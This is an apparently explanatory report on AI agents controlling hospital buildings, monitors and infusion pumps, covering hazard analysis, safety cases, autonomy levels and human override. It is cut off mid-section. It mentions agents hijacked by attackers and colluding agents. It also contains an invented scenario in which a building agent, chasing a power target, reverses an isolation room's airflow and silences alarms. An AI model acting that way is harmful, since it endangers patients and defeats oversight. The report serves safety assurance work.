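# AI agents in charge of hospital buildings, patient monitoring and drug infusions: safety assurance, human override and liability

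## The proposal and the hospital systems it concerns

Hospitals already use a lot of automatic equipment. Door controllers read staff badges, a central computer adjusts heating and ventilation, bedside monitors sound alarms, and pumps push drugs into veins at a set rate. People still choose most of the settings and answer most of the alarms, but AI agents could take over part of that work. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by using an AI model to choose actions and carrying them out through connected tools, with little or no human input at each step.

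James White, chief technology officer of CalypsoAI, which sells security software for AI, wrote in SecurityInfoWatch's *Healthcare Facilities Face a New Threat* (June 2025) that hospitals may "in the not-so-distant future" have agents manage building security and energy use, and also monitor patients in specific cases, "such as administering IV drips". This was a forecast in an article about how attackers could take over agents, and he named no hospital that was doing it. His wording also treats administering a drip as a form of monitoring, though the risks are very different, because an agent that monitors a drip can call a nurse when the bag runs low, while one that administers it sets the rate at which a drug enters the blood.

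White describes an agent as three layers: a purpose, a "brain" made of one or more AI models, and tools. In a hospital, most of the danger comes from the tools. A model that can only read the staff rota can at worst give a wrong answer about it, but with write access to an infusion pump, the same model can change a patient's blood pressure. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software and data on different platforms, makes it easy to attach one agent to many systems. White warns that it could also let a malicious instruction spread faster from one system to the next.

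### Locks and cameras

An electronic access system records only which badge someone presented at which door, whether the door is open, and whether anything is moving in the corridor. Cameras add pictures, and recognition software can detect events in them, such as a person waiting outside the pharmacy at night. Software can issue only a few commands, which lock or unlock a door, change which badges open it, close off a wing, turn a camera or call a guard.

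A door lock responds in under a second, but the harm from an error depends on who is at the door. A locked door delays a resuscitation team when a patient needs immediate treatment. A door that opens by mistake on a dementia ward harms nobody until someone walks through it. Wrong badge permissions can go unnoticed for weeks, until a night-shift nurse cannot get into the drug room.

Cameras also have clinical uses, which makes security and care harder to separate. Oxevision, for example, is a camera-based patient monitor. It is one of three products that *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) examines closely. Wells and Park wrote the paper for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

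### Power and ventilation

The building management system is the computer system that monitors and controls a building's heating, cooling, ventilation and often its power and alarms. Engineers class it as operational technology, meaning hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. HealthTech's *Smart Hospitals Start With Smart Buildings* (2025), a promotional trade article, says such a system can adjust a hospital's airflow, humidity, filtration, temperature and lighting, partly in response to occupancy sensors and weather forecasts. It can also increase the number of air changes in a room when a sensor detects a contaminant. Its commands set fan speeds, damper and valve positions, and which electrical loads run.

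Errors in these systems take effect at very different speeds. A ward cools over hours when its heating fails, and a drug refrigerator warms about as slowly, so staff have time to notice. An isolation room's exhaust fan keeps the room's pressure below that of the corridor so that air flows inward, and the flow can reverse within moments of the fan slowing down. Nobody feels the change, and any infection that follows appears days later, when few people would think to check the fan log. A device without a battery stops as soon as it loses power.

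Vendors already sell platforms that link this group of equipment to the others. HealthTech describes platforms that join ventilation, fire safety, security and clinical equipment. Johnson Controls' *Inside the AI shift reshaping healthcare facilities management* (2026) promotes a single platform for heating and ventilation, utilities, access control and medical equipment. An agent on such a platform would not need separate access to each system, so one faulty or hijacked agent could reach them all.

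### Monitors, pumps and the health record

Bedside monitors measure heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen saturation. They cannot treat the patient, only sound an alarm, which they do very often. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) cites one study of intensive care units that counted an average of 45.5 alarms per patient per hour from all devices. Infusion pumps produced 9.6% of them, or roughly four per patient per hour, and only 7.6% of the pump alarms were true, compared with 36.2% of alarms overall.

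Until the 1970s, gravity drove infusions and staff regulated the drip by hand, according to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*. A smart infusion pump delivers fluid or drug into a vein at a set rate and checks that rate against a library of drug limits. The hospital writes the library, which holds standard concentrations, dose ranges and durations. A soft limit triggers an alert that the nurse can dismiss, while a hard limit blocks the command. For AI systems, "hard limit" is used more broadly to mean a fixed rule outside the AI model that blocks or reduces any command beyond a set bound.

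These limits catch gross mistakes but miss others. UK ITS, the information technology department of the University of Kentucky, gives the example of a nurse who keys in .1 instead of .01, a tenfold overdose. Whether the pump stops it depends on how narrowly the hospital has set the range, and hospitals often set it broadly to reduce alarms. Mamdani and colleagues, a panel of hospital pharmacists and informatics specialists, single out opioids, insulin and heparin as drugs for which doses at the extremes of a broad range may suit a few patients and gravely harm others. Many pumps also have no access to laboratory results or vital signs, so they can check whether a rate is unusual for the drug but not whether it is wrong for the patient.

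The electronic health record holds orders, results and notes. A command to the record adds or changes an entry, such as an order, a patient's weight or an allergy. An entry does no harm until a person or a machine acts on it, which may happen within a minute or a month later. With infusion pumps, how soon an error causes harm depends on the drug. Norepinephrine is a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. It acts within a minute or two and wears off about as fast, so an overdose or an interruption quickly becomes dangerous. If an antibiotic runs at half the intended rate, there are usually hours to correct it.

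### One command, from measurement to action

Closed-loop control is the automatic adjustment of an output, such as a drug rate, from repeated measurements of what it is meant to change. For example, a 70 kg patient might be receiving norepinephrine at 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, with a target mean arterial pressure of at least 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A sensor on an arterial line reads 58. The monitor sends this reading to a controller, the rule or program that turns a measurement into a command. The controller computes a new dose, the pump checks it against its drug library, and the motor speeds up. The vessels narrow, the pressure rises, and the sensor takes the next reading. When a nurse reads the monitor and resets the pump by hand, the nurse does the controller's job.

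The simplest controller is a fixed formula:

new dose = old dose + *k* × (target pressure − measured pressure)

If *k* is 0.002, a value chosen only for illustration, the shortfall of 7 mmHg adds 0.014 and raises the dose to 0.064. At a common dilution of 16 micrograms per millilitre, the pump rate then rises from 13.1 to 16.8 millilitres an hour. An engineer can work out in advance what this rule will do at every pressure and see how it fails. If it recalculates every ten seconds, before the last increase has had time to act, it will keep adding drug and overshoot.

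A learned controller replaces the formula with a function that a computer has fitted to patient records or a simulator. It may use heart rate, laboratory values and the last few hours of treatment as well as the pressure. One way to produce such a function is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and adjusts itself according to the reward that follows. Once training has stopped, the function can be made to give the same dose for the same inputs every time, so testers can test it on millions of cases, but no one can read its rule directly as they can with the formula.

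A language-model agent works through text and tools. It can read the pressure, open the chart, look up the last blood gas, compose a command for the pump and write a note about it. It may take different steps when given the same task again, and this way of working introduces new kinds of error. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* that agents working with health records can plan correctly and still make an invalid tool call or supply malformed parameters, and that small changes in a prompt can alter which tool they use and how.

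The three controllers may respond differently to a false reading. Suppose the pressure sensor hangs on a pole and someone lowers the bed by 10 cm. The sensor is now too high relative to the heart and reads about 7 mmHg too low, though the patient's pressure has not changed. The formula adds norepinephrine. The learned controller probably does the same unless its training data contained enough displaced sensors. The language-model agent might find a note that a nurse has just moved the patient and ask her to check the sensor, but it might equally find a plausible clinical reason for the lower reading and raise the dose. Testers can check the formula by varying the pressure, but for the agent they would have to vary everything it can read and every tool it can use.

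Designers can combine the three. An agent might set only the target pressure and let a formula calculate the dose, just as a building agent might set a room temperature and let an existing thermostat loop control the valve. This limits the agent's direct control, but it can still cause a bad dose by choosing a bad target.

People need to be able to intervene in any such loop. An override is a human action that stops, changes or replaces an automated command. Pump specialists also use the word for a nurse's decision to continue past an alert, which overrules a warning rather than a command. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026), Souza, Mourad and colleagues, who work for the pump maker Baxter, studied alert overrides in the logs of 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. A handover is the transfer of control from an automated system to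 a person, or back.

The system also needs a fallback state, the condition it enters when it can no longer operate safely. Switching off is often the wrong choice. If the norepinephrine controller loses its blood pressure signal and stops the pump, the patient's pressure may collapse within minutes, so holding the last safe rate and calling a nurse is the better default. With an opioid, stopping may well be right, because the danger is that the patient stops breathing. The right fallback for doors also depends on the situation, since exits need to be open in a fire but a secure psychiatric ward normally keeps its doors closed.

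### Degrees of autonomy

How much an agent may do without permission is separate from how it computes. Ye and colleagues sort medical language models into four levels, L0 to L3, by the actions each level permits. At L3, the highest level, an agent prepares an action and waits for a clinician to approve it. The table adds a level above L3 and applies each level to an infusion and to a ventilation system.

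| Level | What the software may do | Norepinephrine infusion | Isolation-room ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, inform | Explain, with no advice on a particular case | Explain what the drug does | Explain why the room needs low pressure |
| L1, transform and aggregate | Extract and combine records | Tabulate six hours of pressures and pump rates | Chart a week of pressure readings |
| L2, decision support | Recommend, but take no action | Recommend a higher rate | Recommend a faster exhaust fan |
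| L3, supervised agent | Plan, call tools, and queue an action for sign-off | Draft the new order for a clinician | Queue the new fan setting for an engineer |
| Beyond L3 | Act without sign-off | Change the rate | Change the fan speed |

White's forecast belongs in the bottom row if "administering" means what it appears to mean. Ordinary thermostats and the closed-loop insulin systems that some people with diabetes use belong there too. A simple controller can therefore have full autonomy over one variable even when a far more capable language model has none. The proposal is unusual because it would put a general-purpose agent in the bottom row for several systems at once.

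Ye and colleagues treat that step as a future possibility. They suggest that agents might eventually carry out low-risk steps that a hospital has approved in advance, under explicit policies and fine-grained access controls, and they expect hospital-scale systems of cooperating agents that pass cases to clinicians at set points. Before that, they want the systems tested in simulation and then in shadow deployment, where they run on live data without acting on it. They also argue that a system should act only where it can meet a target level of risk and should otherwise defer. They prefer 99% accuracy on a fifth of the tasks to 80% accuracy on four-fifths of them. Out of 100 tasks, the first system makes 0.2 errors but requires staff time for the 80 tasks it refers, while the second makes 16 errors and refers 20.

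### What hospitals have in use in late 2026

No hospital is known to have put one agent in charge of doors, ventilation and infusions. The agents that hospitals are buying or testing mostly handle paperwork. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, has begun a 15-month "Agentic Hospital" programme with Hyland and Amazon Web Services, with funding from NHS England. According to ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026), the programme starts with two administrative tasks. In the first, agents match suppliers' statements with invoices and flag discrepancies, while staff continue the manual process so that the hospital can compare the results.

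Commercial products follow a similar pattern. *Scale AI Launches Five On-Premises Hospital AI Agents* (Cross, 2026), a short trade-news report, describes agents for scheduling, order guidance, record summaries, incident investigation and documentation review. All of them prepare work for a person to check. The report also covers a GE HealthCare product that uses bed, staffing and patient data to forecast capacity shortages up to 72 hours ahead. A tool from Epic, a health-records supplier, listens to a consultation, drafts the note and proposes orders for the clinician to confirm. On the scale above, the forecasts belong at L1 or L2, and the proposed orders at L2 or L3.

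Software can be hard to overrule even when it doesn't control equipment. Wells and Park open with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who encounters at least eight kinds of AI in one twelve-hour shift. She didn't want to work that shift, but she could find nobody on the staff with the power to override the scheduling system. The story illustrates how a hospital can introduce automation without giving anyone on the ward a way to stop it, though it does not measure how common this is.

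It is less clear how often AI models control equipment in facilities departments, where building management systems have long done so by fixed rules. Johnson Controls, which sells building systems, reports from its own survey that 65% of healthcare facility managers use AI. Of those with AI deployments, 58% use it for security, safety and access control, or about 38% of all the managers if both figures come from the same sample. More than half of healthcare facility managers in the survey use AI to optimise energy performance. These categories do not distinguish a program that recommends a fan schedule from one that sets the fan, or a camera that flags an intruder from software that locks the door.

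Some AI-driven machines do act physically. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* describes robots that carry specimens, medications and equipment, and one that moves empty beds. The robots that take drugs to the ward do not set the doses.

AI agents at the bedside are still mostly hypothetical. Shez Partovi, an executive at Philips, which makes patient monitors, imagines an agent that notices from device data and a camera that an oxygen probe has slipped off a patient's finger. The agent asks the patient to adjust it and calls the nurse only if the reading does not recover. Partovi (2026) also says in *From alarm fatigue to intelligent intervention* that such agents will not radically change bedside care "tomorrow". Mamdani and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no AI algorithm in any smart pump, and they called fully automated, closed-loop AI a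 future goal. Researchers have, however, tested other automatic controllers of drug delivery on patients.

An agent that ran infusions would need a data link to the pump, and many hospitals have not built one. The usual link connects the pump to the health record. It sends the doctor's order to the pump, so the nurse does not have to type it in, and sends the chart a record of what the pump delivered. *Smart Pumps*, from KLAS, a firm that rates hospital technology, counts a whole organisation as integrated if even one of its hospitals has both functions.

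The estimate in widest circulation is that 9% to 15% of US hospitals have such a link. Mamdani and colleagues repeat it in their 2026 article, but they date it to 2021, and they took it from Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability*, a review by employees of the pump manufacturer Becton Dickinson that relies on earlier surveys. The same review puts the share of US hospitals with smart pumps at 87.9% in 2020. So most hospitals had the pumps and few had connected them, and the share today is probably higher:

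- Hess and Warburton (2017) counted roughly 200 hospitals with two-way links, up from a handful a few years before.
- Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023), in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*, still described the technology as poorly implemented across US hospitals.
- *Smart Pump Optimization Trends* (2025), a pharmacy trade magazine's survey, found that just over four in ten facilities exchange data with their pumps in both directions. It does not specify that the other end is the health record, and a pump can also exchange data with a server that updates its drug library.
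- BD, as Becton Dickinson now styles itself, advertises more than 1,000 sites live with its own link. This is a marketing figure, and a site need not be a hospital or be in the United States.

For comparison, 9% to 15% of the roughly 6,000 US hospitals would be 540 to 900.

The link seems to prevent some mistakes where it exists. Borrelli and colleagues found three before-and-after studies, none of which measured harm to patients. In the two that counted the errors a link could affect, those errors fell by 15.4% and 54.8%. Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, reviewed five before-and-after studies and judged all of them at serious risk of bias. None had a concurrent control group, and staff may have changed their habits over the same months.

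The link also carries less information than a closed loop would need. It fills in the rate a doctor has ordered, and a nurse then checks the screen and starts the infusion, but it does not usually send the patient's blood pressure to the pump. To run the norepinephrine loop described above, a hospital would have to add that connection and let software change the rate while nobody is at the bedside.

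## Hazard analyses and safety arguments made before deployment

Before a hospital lets software change a drug rate with nobody at the bedside, engineers and clinicians can carry out a hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways the system could cause harm and for the barriers that prevent or limit it. They can then write down why they believe the system is safe enough to use. They can do all this before the machine exists, and one British project did much of it for an insulin pump that nobody has built.

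### An insulin pump that sets its own rate

The SAM project published its final report in February 2022. Human Reliability Associates, a safety consultancy, worked on the project with NHS Digital, a government body for health IT in England, and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital. According to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, they studied the clinical system around the pump rather than the technology itself, and asked how well existing safety methods could evaluate that system.

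More than 70% of hospital patients receive intravenous treatment (Mamdani and colleagues), so infusion errors can affect many people. In *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) cite an estimate of up to 237 million medication errors of all kinds in England each year, which cause more than 700 deaths. They hope an autonomous pump could reduce the infusion errors among them.

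Sujan and colleagues imagine a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes, pneumonia and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) who needs intravenous insulin. Barcodes identify the patient, nurse, prescription and syringe. If they match, the pump programs itself, selects its soft and hard rate limits and starts without human confirmation. Another device continuously measures blood sugar in samples from a central vein. Within the limits, the pump learns how the patient responds to insulin and adjusts the rate before blood sugar drifts. Sujan and colleagues place this pump at level 5 on a scale they adapted from one for self-driving cars, and today's smart pumps at level 2. This scale differs from the L0 to L3 scale of Ye and colleagues.

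### Three analyses of the same pump

One of the SAM team's three methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), starts from how people really work. Analysts split the work into functions, such as ordering a drug or checking a syringe, and describe six aspects of each: its input, output, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. They then ask how each function varies from day to day and how that affects the functions connected to it. For *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (2020), Furniss, Nelson and colleagues met roughly monthly between September 2018 and May 2019 to map infusions in a 20-bed intensive care unit with about one nurse per patient and paper prescription charts. Their map has 38 functions.

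It shows many departures from the official procedure, most of them for good reasons. A doctor busy with an emergency gives a verbal order and writes the prescription afterwards. When an infusion is about to run out and no doctor is free, the nurse continues it and gets the new order later. A patient may be on 10 to 20 infusions through a few lines, so the nurse decides which drugs go first, and a spike in blood sugar can make insulin more urgent. A second nurse should check each infusion before it starts, but the two may check together, check afterwards or skip the check. One policy forbids nurses to leave their own patient, while another requires them to go and check a colleague's infusion.

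The autonomous pump would fit badly into this unit because it starts only when the barcodes match a prescription. A nurse who can see that a patient needs insulin would have to wait for a doctor to enter the order. Sujan and colleagues suggest a manual override, with reminders to the doctor to complete the order. The map also points to a less obvious problem with interruptions. If a nurse pauses the insulin to free a line for an antibiotic, the patient's blood sugar rises. A pump with no record of why it was paused may respond to the rise as if the patient needed more insulin, and restart too fast when the line is free again.

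Furniss and colleagues left out ordinary failures, such as an omitted step or the wrong syringe, because they wanted to understand why people adapt and thought a list of errors would distract from that. They also did not judge whether a skipped check was good or bad. Their analysis helps a designer see what a pump must accommodate in this unit, but not what happens when a sensor fails.

SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, covers the human errors that FRAM leaves out. Analysts break a task into small steps and check each one against a list of error types, such as omitting the step or doing the right thing to the wrong object. They then look for conditions that make the error more likely, such as interruptions or similar packaging, and try to design them out. The SAM team's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* (University of York) gives the example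 of someone printing a label and sticking it on the wrong syringe.

A nurse programming one of today's pumps might notice that a syringe was mislabelled. The autonomous pump would read the barcode on the label, find that it matched the prescription and start. If the syringe held another drug instead of insulin, the patient's blood sugar would stay high and the pump would keep raising the rate until it reached the hard limit for insulin. The Derby unit already uses ready-made insulin syringes, which makes a labelling mistake on the ward less likely, but the hospital then depends on whoever filled the syringes to have labelled them correctly.

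Technical faults are mostly outside SHERPA's scope. The SAM team's examples are a network failure that cuts the pump off from the hospital's IT system, and a software update that cancels the pump's current request to operate outside clinical guidelines.

Bow-tie analysis is better suited to such faults. The team used NHS Digital's version, the Safety Modelling, Assurance and Reporting Toolset. Analysts write the hazard in the middle of a page. They put the causes on the left, with the barriers that should stop them, and the consequences on the right, with the barriers that limit the harm. They then note what could weaken each barrier. The University of York's example hazard is a pump that "wrongly assumes it has authority to operate outside of clinical guidelines".

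Below is a simple bow-tie for this hazard, with illustrative figures, causes and barriers. In this example, the unit's guideline limits insulin to 6 units an hour, but a doctor has allowed the pump to deliver up to 10 until the evening.

- On the left, a software update cancels the permission, but the network is down and the pump never receives the cancellation. A permission that lapses unless the pump renews it every few minutes would prevent this.
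- Also on the left, staff move the pump to another patient with the old permission still in its memory. The barrier is to tie each permission to one patient's barcode.
- On the right, the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low, and a sedated patient cannot report any symptoms. A low-sugar alarm and the nurse's hourly check limit the harm.

If the alarm takes its readings from the same blood-sampling device as the pump, a falsely high reading will raise the insulin rate and keep the alarm silent. A bow-tie diagram can reveal this because analysts have to ask what would weaken the alarm. It is less good at showing how people behave. The nurse's hourly check appears as a single box, which doesn't show that she may be in the next bay checking someone else's infusion.

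These comparisons rest mainly on the theory behind each method. The University of York points out that nobody can run a fair trial of one method against another, because analysts differ and the same analyst learns more about the ward with each attempt. It is sensible to use more than one method. SAM recommended that analysts study the whole clinical pathway or system, which would include the nurse in the next bay.

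### From hazards to a safety case

The pump's developer needs a safety case, not just a list of hazards and barriers, to show that the pump is safe enough to use. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out an eight-stage method for building one and includes reusable patterns of argument, drawn as diagrams of claims. The guidance was first issued in 2022 and revised in July 2026.

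For the insulin pump, the top claim would be that it is sufficiently safe throughout its operating life. SACE assumes that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined, though Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that finding a definition can be extremely hard. People may tolerate a different level of risk from a machine than from a nurse, and the machine brings new risks along with its benefits. A hospital might, for instance, require the pump to cause no more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar per thousand patient-days than its nurses do now.

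The argument then has two parts. The first covers the pump under its intended operating conditions, which the developer has to write down and justify. These might be adult patients with one nurse each, a single insulin concentration, a working blood-sampling device and a connection to the prescription system. The developer lists the hazardous scenarios that could arise under these conditions and shows that the design deals with each one.

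The second part covers situations outside the pump's intended conditions, such as a blocked sampling line or a CT scan, for which the Derby staff disconnect all but the most critical infusions. The developer has to show that the pump can detect these situations and then safely hand over control or enter a fallback state.

Developers break each claim down until they can support it with evidence. For example, they might claim that the pump never exceeds the guideline without a valid permission. This requires the hospital's IT system to withdraw a permission within a minute of its cancellation, and the pump to return to the guideline limit if it cannot renew the permission for five minutes. Engineers can then disconnect the network a few hundred times and record how long the pump takes to slow down. SACE also requires a separate argument for confidence at certain points, such as whether the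 list of hazards is complete enough. The FRAM, SHERPA and bow-tie results would be evidence for that argument.

SACE does not cover individual components. For a component that uses machine learning, such as a model that predicts a patient's response to insulin, developers can use AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), a companion method from York. They set safety requirements for the model, justify the choice of training data, document the training, test the model on cases it has not seen, and check it again inside the finished system. This is a lot of work for an insulin model, but it is feasible because the inputs are a few numbers, the output is a rate, and the developer can count how many older patients with sepsis are in the data.

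Both methods would be much harder to apply if a general-purpose language model controlled the pump. This is an inference from what the methods require, since neither is known to have been tried on a hospital agent. The first difficulty is that the model's training data was not collected for insulin dosing, and the companies that train such models rarely let customers inspect the data. The pump's developer would therefore usually have to justify data they could not see.

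The operating conditions are also difficult to define. An insulin controller leaves its intended conditions when a number goes out of range or a signal stops, and engineers can program it to detect both. An agent that reads the chart may leave its intended conditions because of an oddly worded nursing note, and nobody may notice. Engineers cannot test such an agent on every note a nurse might write, and the sensitivity to wording that Ye and colleagues report suggests that passing a test is weak evidence that the agent will handle similar cases. The evidence also applies to only one version of the model, which the supplier may replace several times a year.

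A developer can avoid much of this by letting the agent choose only the target, as in the norepinephrine example, and writing the safety case on the assumption that any target may be wrong. Hard limits on the infusion rate would not catch a target of 5 millimoles per litre for a patient who should be at 9. The developer therefore still needs either tighter limits on the target or a safety argument about the model.

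### Authority for each action

Limits of this kind can be set only after someone has decided what the agent may do. In the opinion piece *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents*, the risk consultant Tsipursky (2026) proposes that hospitals draw up an authority map for every agent they run or test. The map would name a responsible person and list the systems and data the agent may access, the actions it may take alone and the actions that need human authorisation. Hospitals already control who and what can open a patient's record. Tsipursky observes that an agent with that access may also be able to move an appointment, message the patient or delegate a task to another agent, and that the access rules do not determine whether it should.

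A map does not help with agents the hospital does not know about. Tsipursky cites a September 2026 survey, published by the access-control vendor Imprivata, in which 72% of 250 US healthcare leaders reported AI tools or agents deployed without formal IT approval. The figure includes simple tools as well as agents, so it probably overstates the number of unknown agents. Tsipursky also warns that limits on each agent may not limit a group of them, citing the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of supposedly isolated agents worked together.

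*Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that decides authority separately for each proposed action. The scheme is designed for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, where a decision can often wait hours or days.

| Route | When it applies | If no clinician responds |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic execution | Low-risk administrative steps, such as a refill reminder, when confidence is high and the patient resembles those in the training data | The action has already happened |
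| Clinician review | Treatment changes near the risk threshold, or moderate confidence | The recommended action goes ahead after a set time |
| Clinician decision | High risk, low confidence, an unusual patient, or a conflict with the patient's wishes | Nothing happens |

Clinical and regulatory rules set the risk threshold, so the software cannot change it through learning. A separate check screens for unusual patients, because a model can make wrong predictions with high confidence for types of patient missing from its training data. Rules on consent and on how often to contact a patient run outside the model and block any action that breaks them.

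In one example from Sujan and colleagues, the SAM pump calculates a 70% chance that the patient needs to move to a different insulin scale and a 30% chance that the current one is right. It makes the change and displays an uncertainty marker. If 70% counts as moderate confidence, under Singh and colleagues' rules the pump would instead send the change to a clinician first, and make it only after approval or after the time ran out.

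Infusions involve far more decisions than chronic care. An insulin pump that adjusts its rate every five minutes requires 288 decisions a day, or 5,760 in a ward of 20 such patients. Clinicians could not review each one, so a workable scheme would approve a range, such as any rate up to 6 units an hour, and send them only requests to go outside it. Waiting for approval also has a different effect, because an unapproved reminder is not sent, whereas a pump keeps delivering insulin at the old rate.

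Singh and colleagues used simulated patients with high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes to test how their software learns. They did not test the routing; doing so would require a model of how clinicians respond to it. They expect actions to move to more automatic routes as the software builds up a good record, but they have not yet worked out when that would be safe.

### Illustrative example: an agent sheds electrical load

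SACE deals with one autonomous system at a time, and separate analyses can miss connections between hazards in a shared building. The following case and its figures are invented. On a hot afternoon, a hospital is about to exceed its agreed peak demand for electricity. A building agent must cut 200 kilowatts within ten minutes or the hospital will pay a penalty. The agent is allowed to slow fans and switch off non-essential circuits. After turning down the office cooling and the corridor lights, it is still slightly short of the target, so it slows an exhaust fan on the fourth floor by a quarter and switches off a circuit labelled "corridor equipment".

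The exhaust fan serves an isolation room for a patient with tuberculosis. It normally extracts 500 cubic metres of air an hour while the supply fan delivers 400, so the other 100 flow in from the corridor. At three-quarters speed it extracts only 375, which is 25 less than the supply, so air flows out of the room into the corridor. If the agent had also cut the supply by a quarter, to 300, 75 cubic metres an hour would still have flowed in, though the room would have had fewer air changes.

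The circuit powers a network cabinet. A patient in the next room is on an insulin pump like SAM's, and in this hospital the pump receives its blood sugar readings over the network. The bedside monitor keeps working because it is on the emergency supply, but its alarms no longer reach the nurses' station, and the pump no longer receives readings.

The agent stayed within its permissions. The fan's label dated from before the hospital converted the room, and the building management system had no information about who was in it. The agent's objective was based only on kilowatts. Before the hospital had an agent, an engineer who needed to shed load would phone the ward first. The agent does not make that call, which isn't in any procedure, but a FRAM study would probably have identified it.

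Several barriers could have stopped the accident or limited it, but each has a weakness:

| Barrier | Intended effect | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List of protected equipment | The agent cannot touch isolation-room fans or network cabinets | The list uses the old labels |
| Hard limit in the fan controller | The exhaust always exceeds the supply by a set margin | An engineer bypassed it during maintenance |
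| Approval for clinical floors | An engineer approves each change | The change goes ahead if nobody replies |
| Room-pressure alarm | Staff learn that the airflow has reversed | The signal passes through the network cabinet |
| Low-sugar alarm | A nurse reaches the patient in time | The signal passes through the network cabinet |

Both alarms depend on the cabinet, so the command that endangers the patient with diabetes also silences the warnings in both rooms. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to look for such failures throughout the design. Two teams could easily miss it if one drew a bow-tie diagram for the ventilation and the other drew one for the pump, because each diagram would show a working alarm.

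The hospital also gained very little. A fan's power use varies roughly with the cube of its speed, so slowing a one-kilowatt fan by a quarter saves about 0.6 kilowatts out of the 200. Keeping the agent away from isolation rooms altogether would have made almost no difference to power use.

Each device needs its own fallback state. The fan's local controller should restore full exhaust as soon as the room pressure is wrong, without waiting for the agent. For the pump, holding the last safe rate is a reasonable default for norepinephrine, but insulin would keep lowering the patient's blood sugar with nobody able to see it fall. Stopping the insulin lets blood sugar rise, which usually leaves more time to respond. Clinicians might choose a low preset rate for a short period, with an alarm on the pump itself and a nurse measuring blood sugar by hand. The agent should restore power to the cabinet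 and stop shedding load on clinical floors, even though the hospital will have to pay the penalty.

### What analysis on paper cannot establish

Hazard analyses do not show how often harm will occur. Suppose three barriers each fail once in every 100 times they are needed. If they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million times. But if a shared cause, such as a fault in the network cabinet, disables all three once in 1,000 times, that estimate is a thousand times too low. A diagram can suggest that a shared cause exists, but the hospital needs tests or failure records to find out how often it occurs.

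Analysts also cannot prove that they have found every hazard. SAM specified what its pump would do but had no working algorithm to examine, so nobody could check what the pump would learn from a faulty sensor. The FRAM map describes one unit in 2018 and 2019, when it used paper charts and nurses programmed the pumps themselves. An autonomous pump would change that work and replace some of the habits on the map with new ones. Researchers have to observe whether nurses would notice a bad decision in time.

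An analysis done on paper also cannot show whether a learned controller treats patients well. Sujan and colleagues mention the AI Clinician, a program that learned from patient records to recommend sepsis treatment. According to its critics, it seemed to have learned not to treat very ill patients. The SAM team had no trained program to examine, as those critics did.

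## Patient trials of automatic drug delivery and AI monitoring

Nobody has built SAM's insulin pump, so its effect on patients is unknown. Doctors used simpler automatic controllers in the 1970s to lower dangerously high blood pressure, and researchers have since compared newer ones with doctors and nurses in randomized trials. Most of these controllers use fixed rules to hold one or two measurements near a target. Several adjust vasopressors, like the norepinephrine loop described earlier.

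### From the blood pressure sensor to the pump

*Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sensor-to-pump loop as in that example, with added safeguards. Software discards readings that cannot be right, such as a spike when a nurse flushes the line, before they reach the controller. The whole loop also has alarms, dose limits and a switch back to manual control.

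The case for automating blood pressure control is that people cannot watch a monitor all the time. Clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond when pressure drops, according to Felippe and colleagues, and norepinephrine infusions leave patients outside the target range for about half the treatment time.

The sensor limits what any controller can do. An arm cuff measures blood pressure every one to five minutes, and between readings the controller relies on the last one. A finger cuff measures continuously but loses accuracy when the patient moves or the fingers are cold. Vasopressors also narrow the vessels in the finger, so the signal may get worse just when the controller is giving more drug. A catheter in an artery measures every heartbeat and is the most reliable of the three, but many patients don't otherwise need one. It still gives a false reading if there is an air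 bubble in the line or the sensor is at the wrong height.

Delay is the other constraint. Felippe and colleagues give the total delay, from a change in blood pressure to the drug's effect, as two to four minutes with an arm cuff and 10 to 30 seconds with an arterial catheter. They also say a change in the norepinephrine infusion rate takes three to five minutes to act, so the 10 to 30 seconds presumably covers only the electronics.

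A controller that ignores this delay can do a lot of harm. In the earlier norepinephrine example, the formula added 0.014 micrograms per kilogram per minute when the reading was 58 mmHg. If the formula recalculates every ten seconds and the reading stays at 58 for three minutes, 18 such additions raise the dose from 0.05 to about 0.30, six times the starting dose, before the first increase has taken full effect. Designers therefore limit how fast the rate may change and make the controller wait between commands.

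### A published rule at three blood pressures

One of the simplest published controllers gives phenylephrine, another vasopressor, during caesarean sections under spinal anaesthesia, which tends to lower blood pressure. Felippe and colleagues give its rule as:

rate = (10 − error%) × 3 mL/h, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 60

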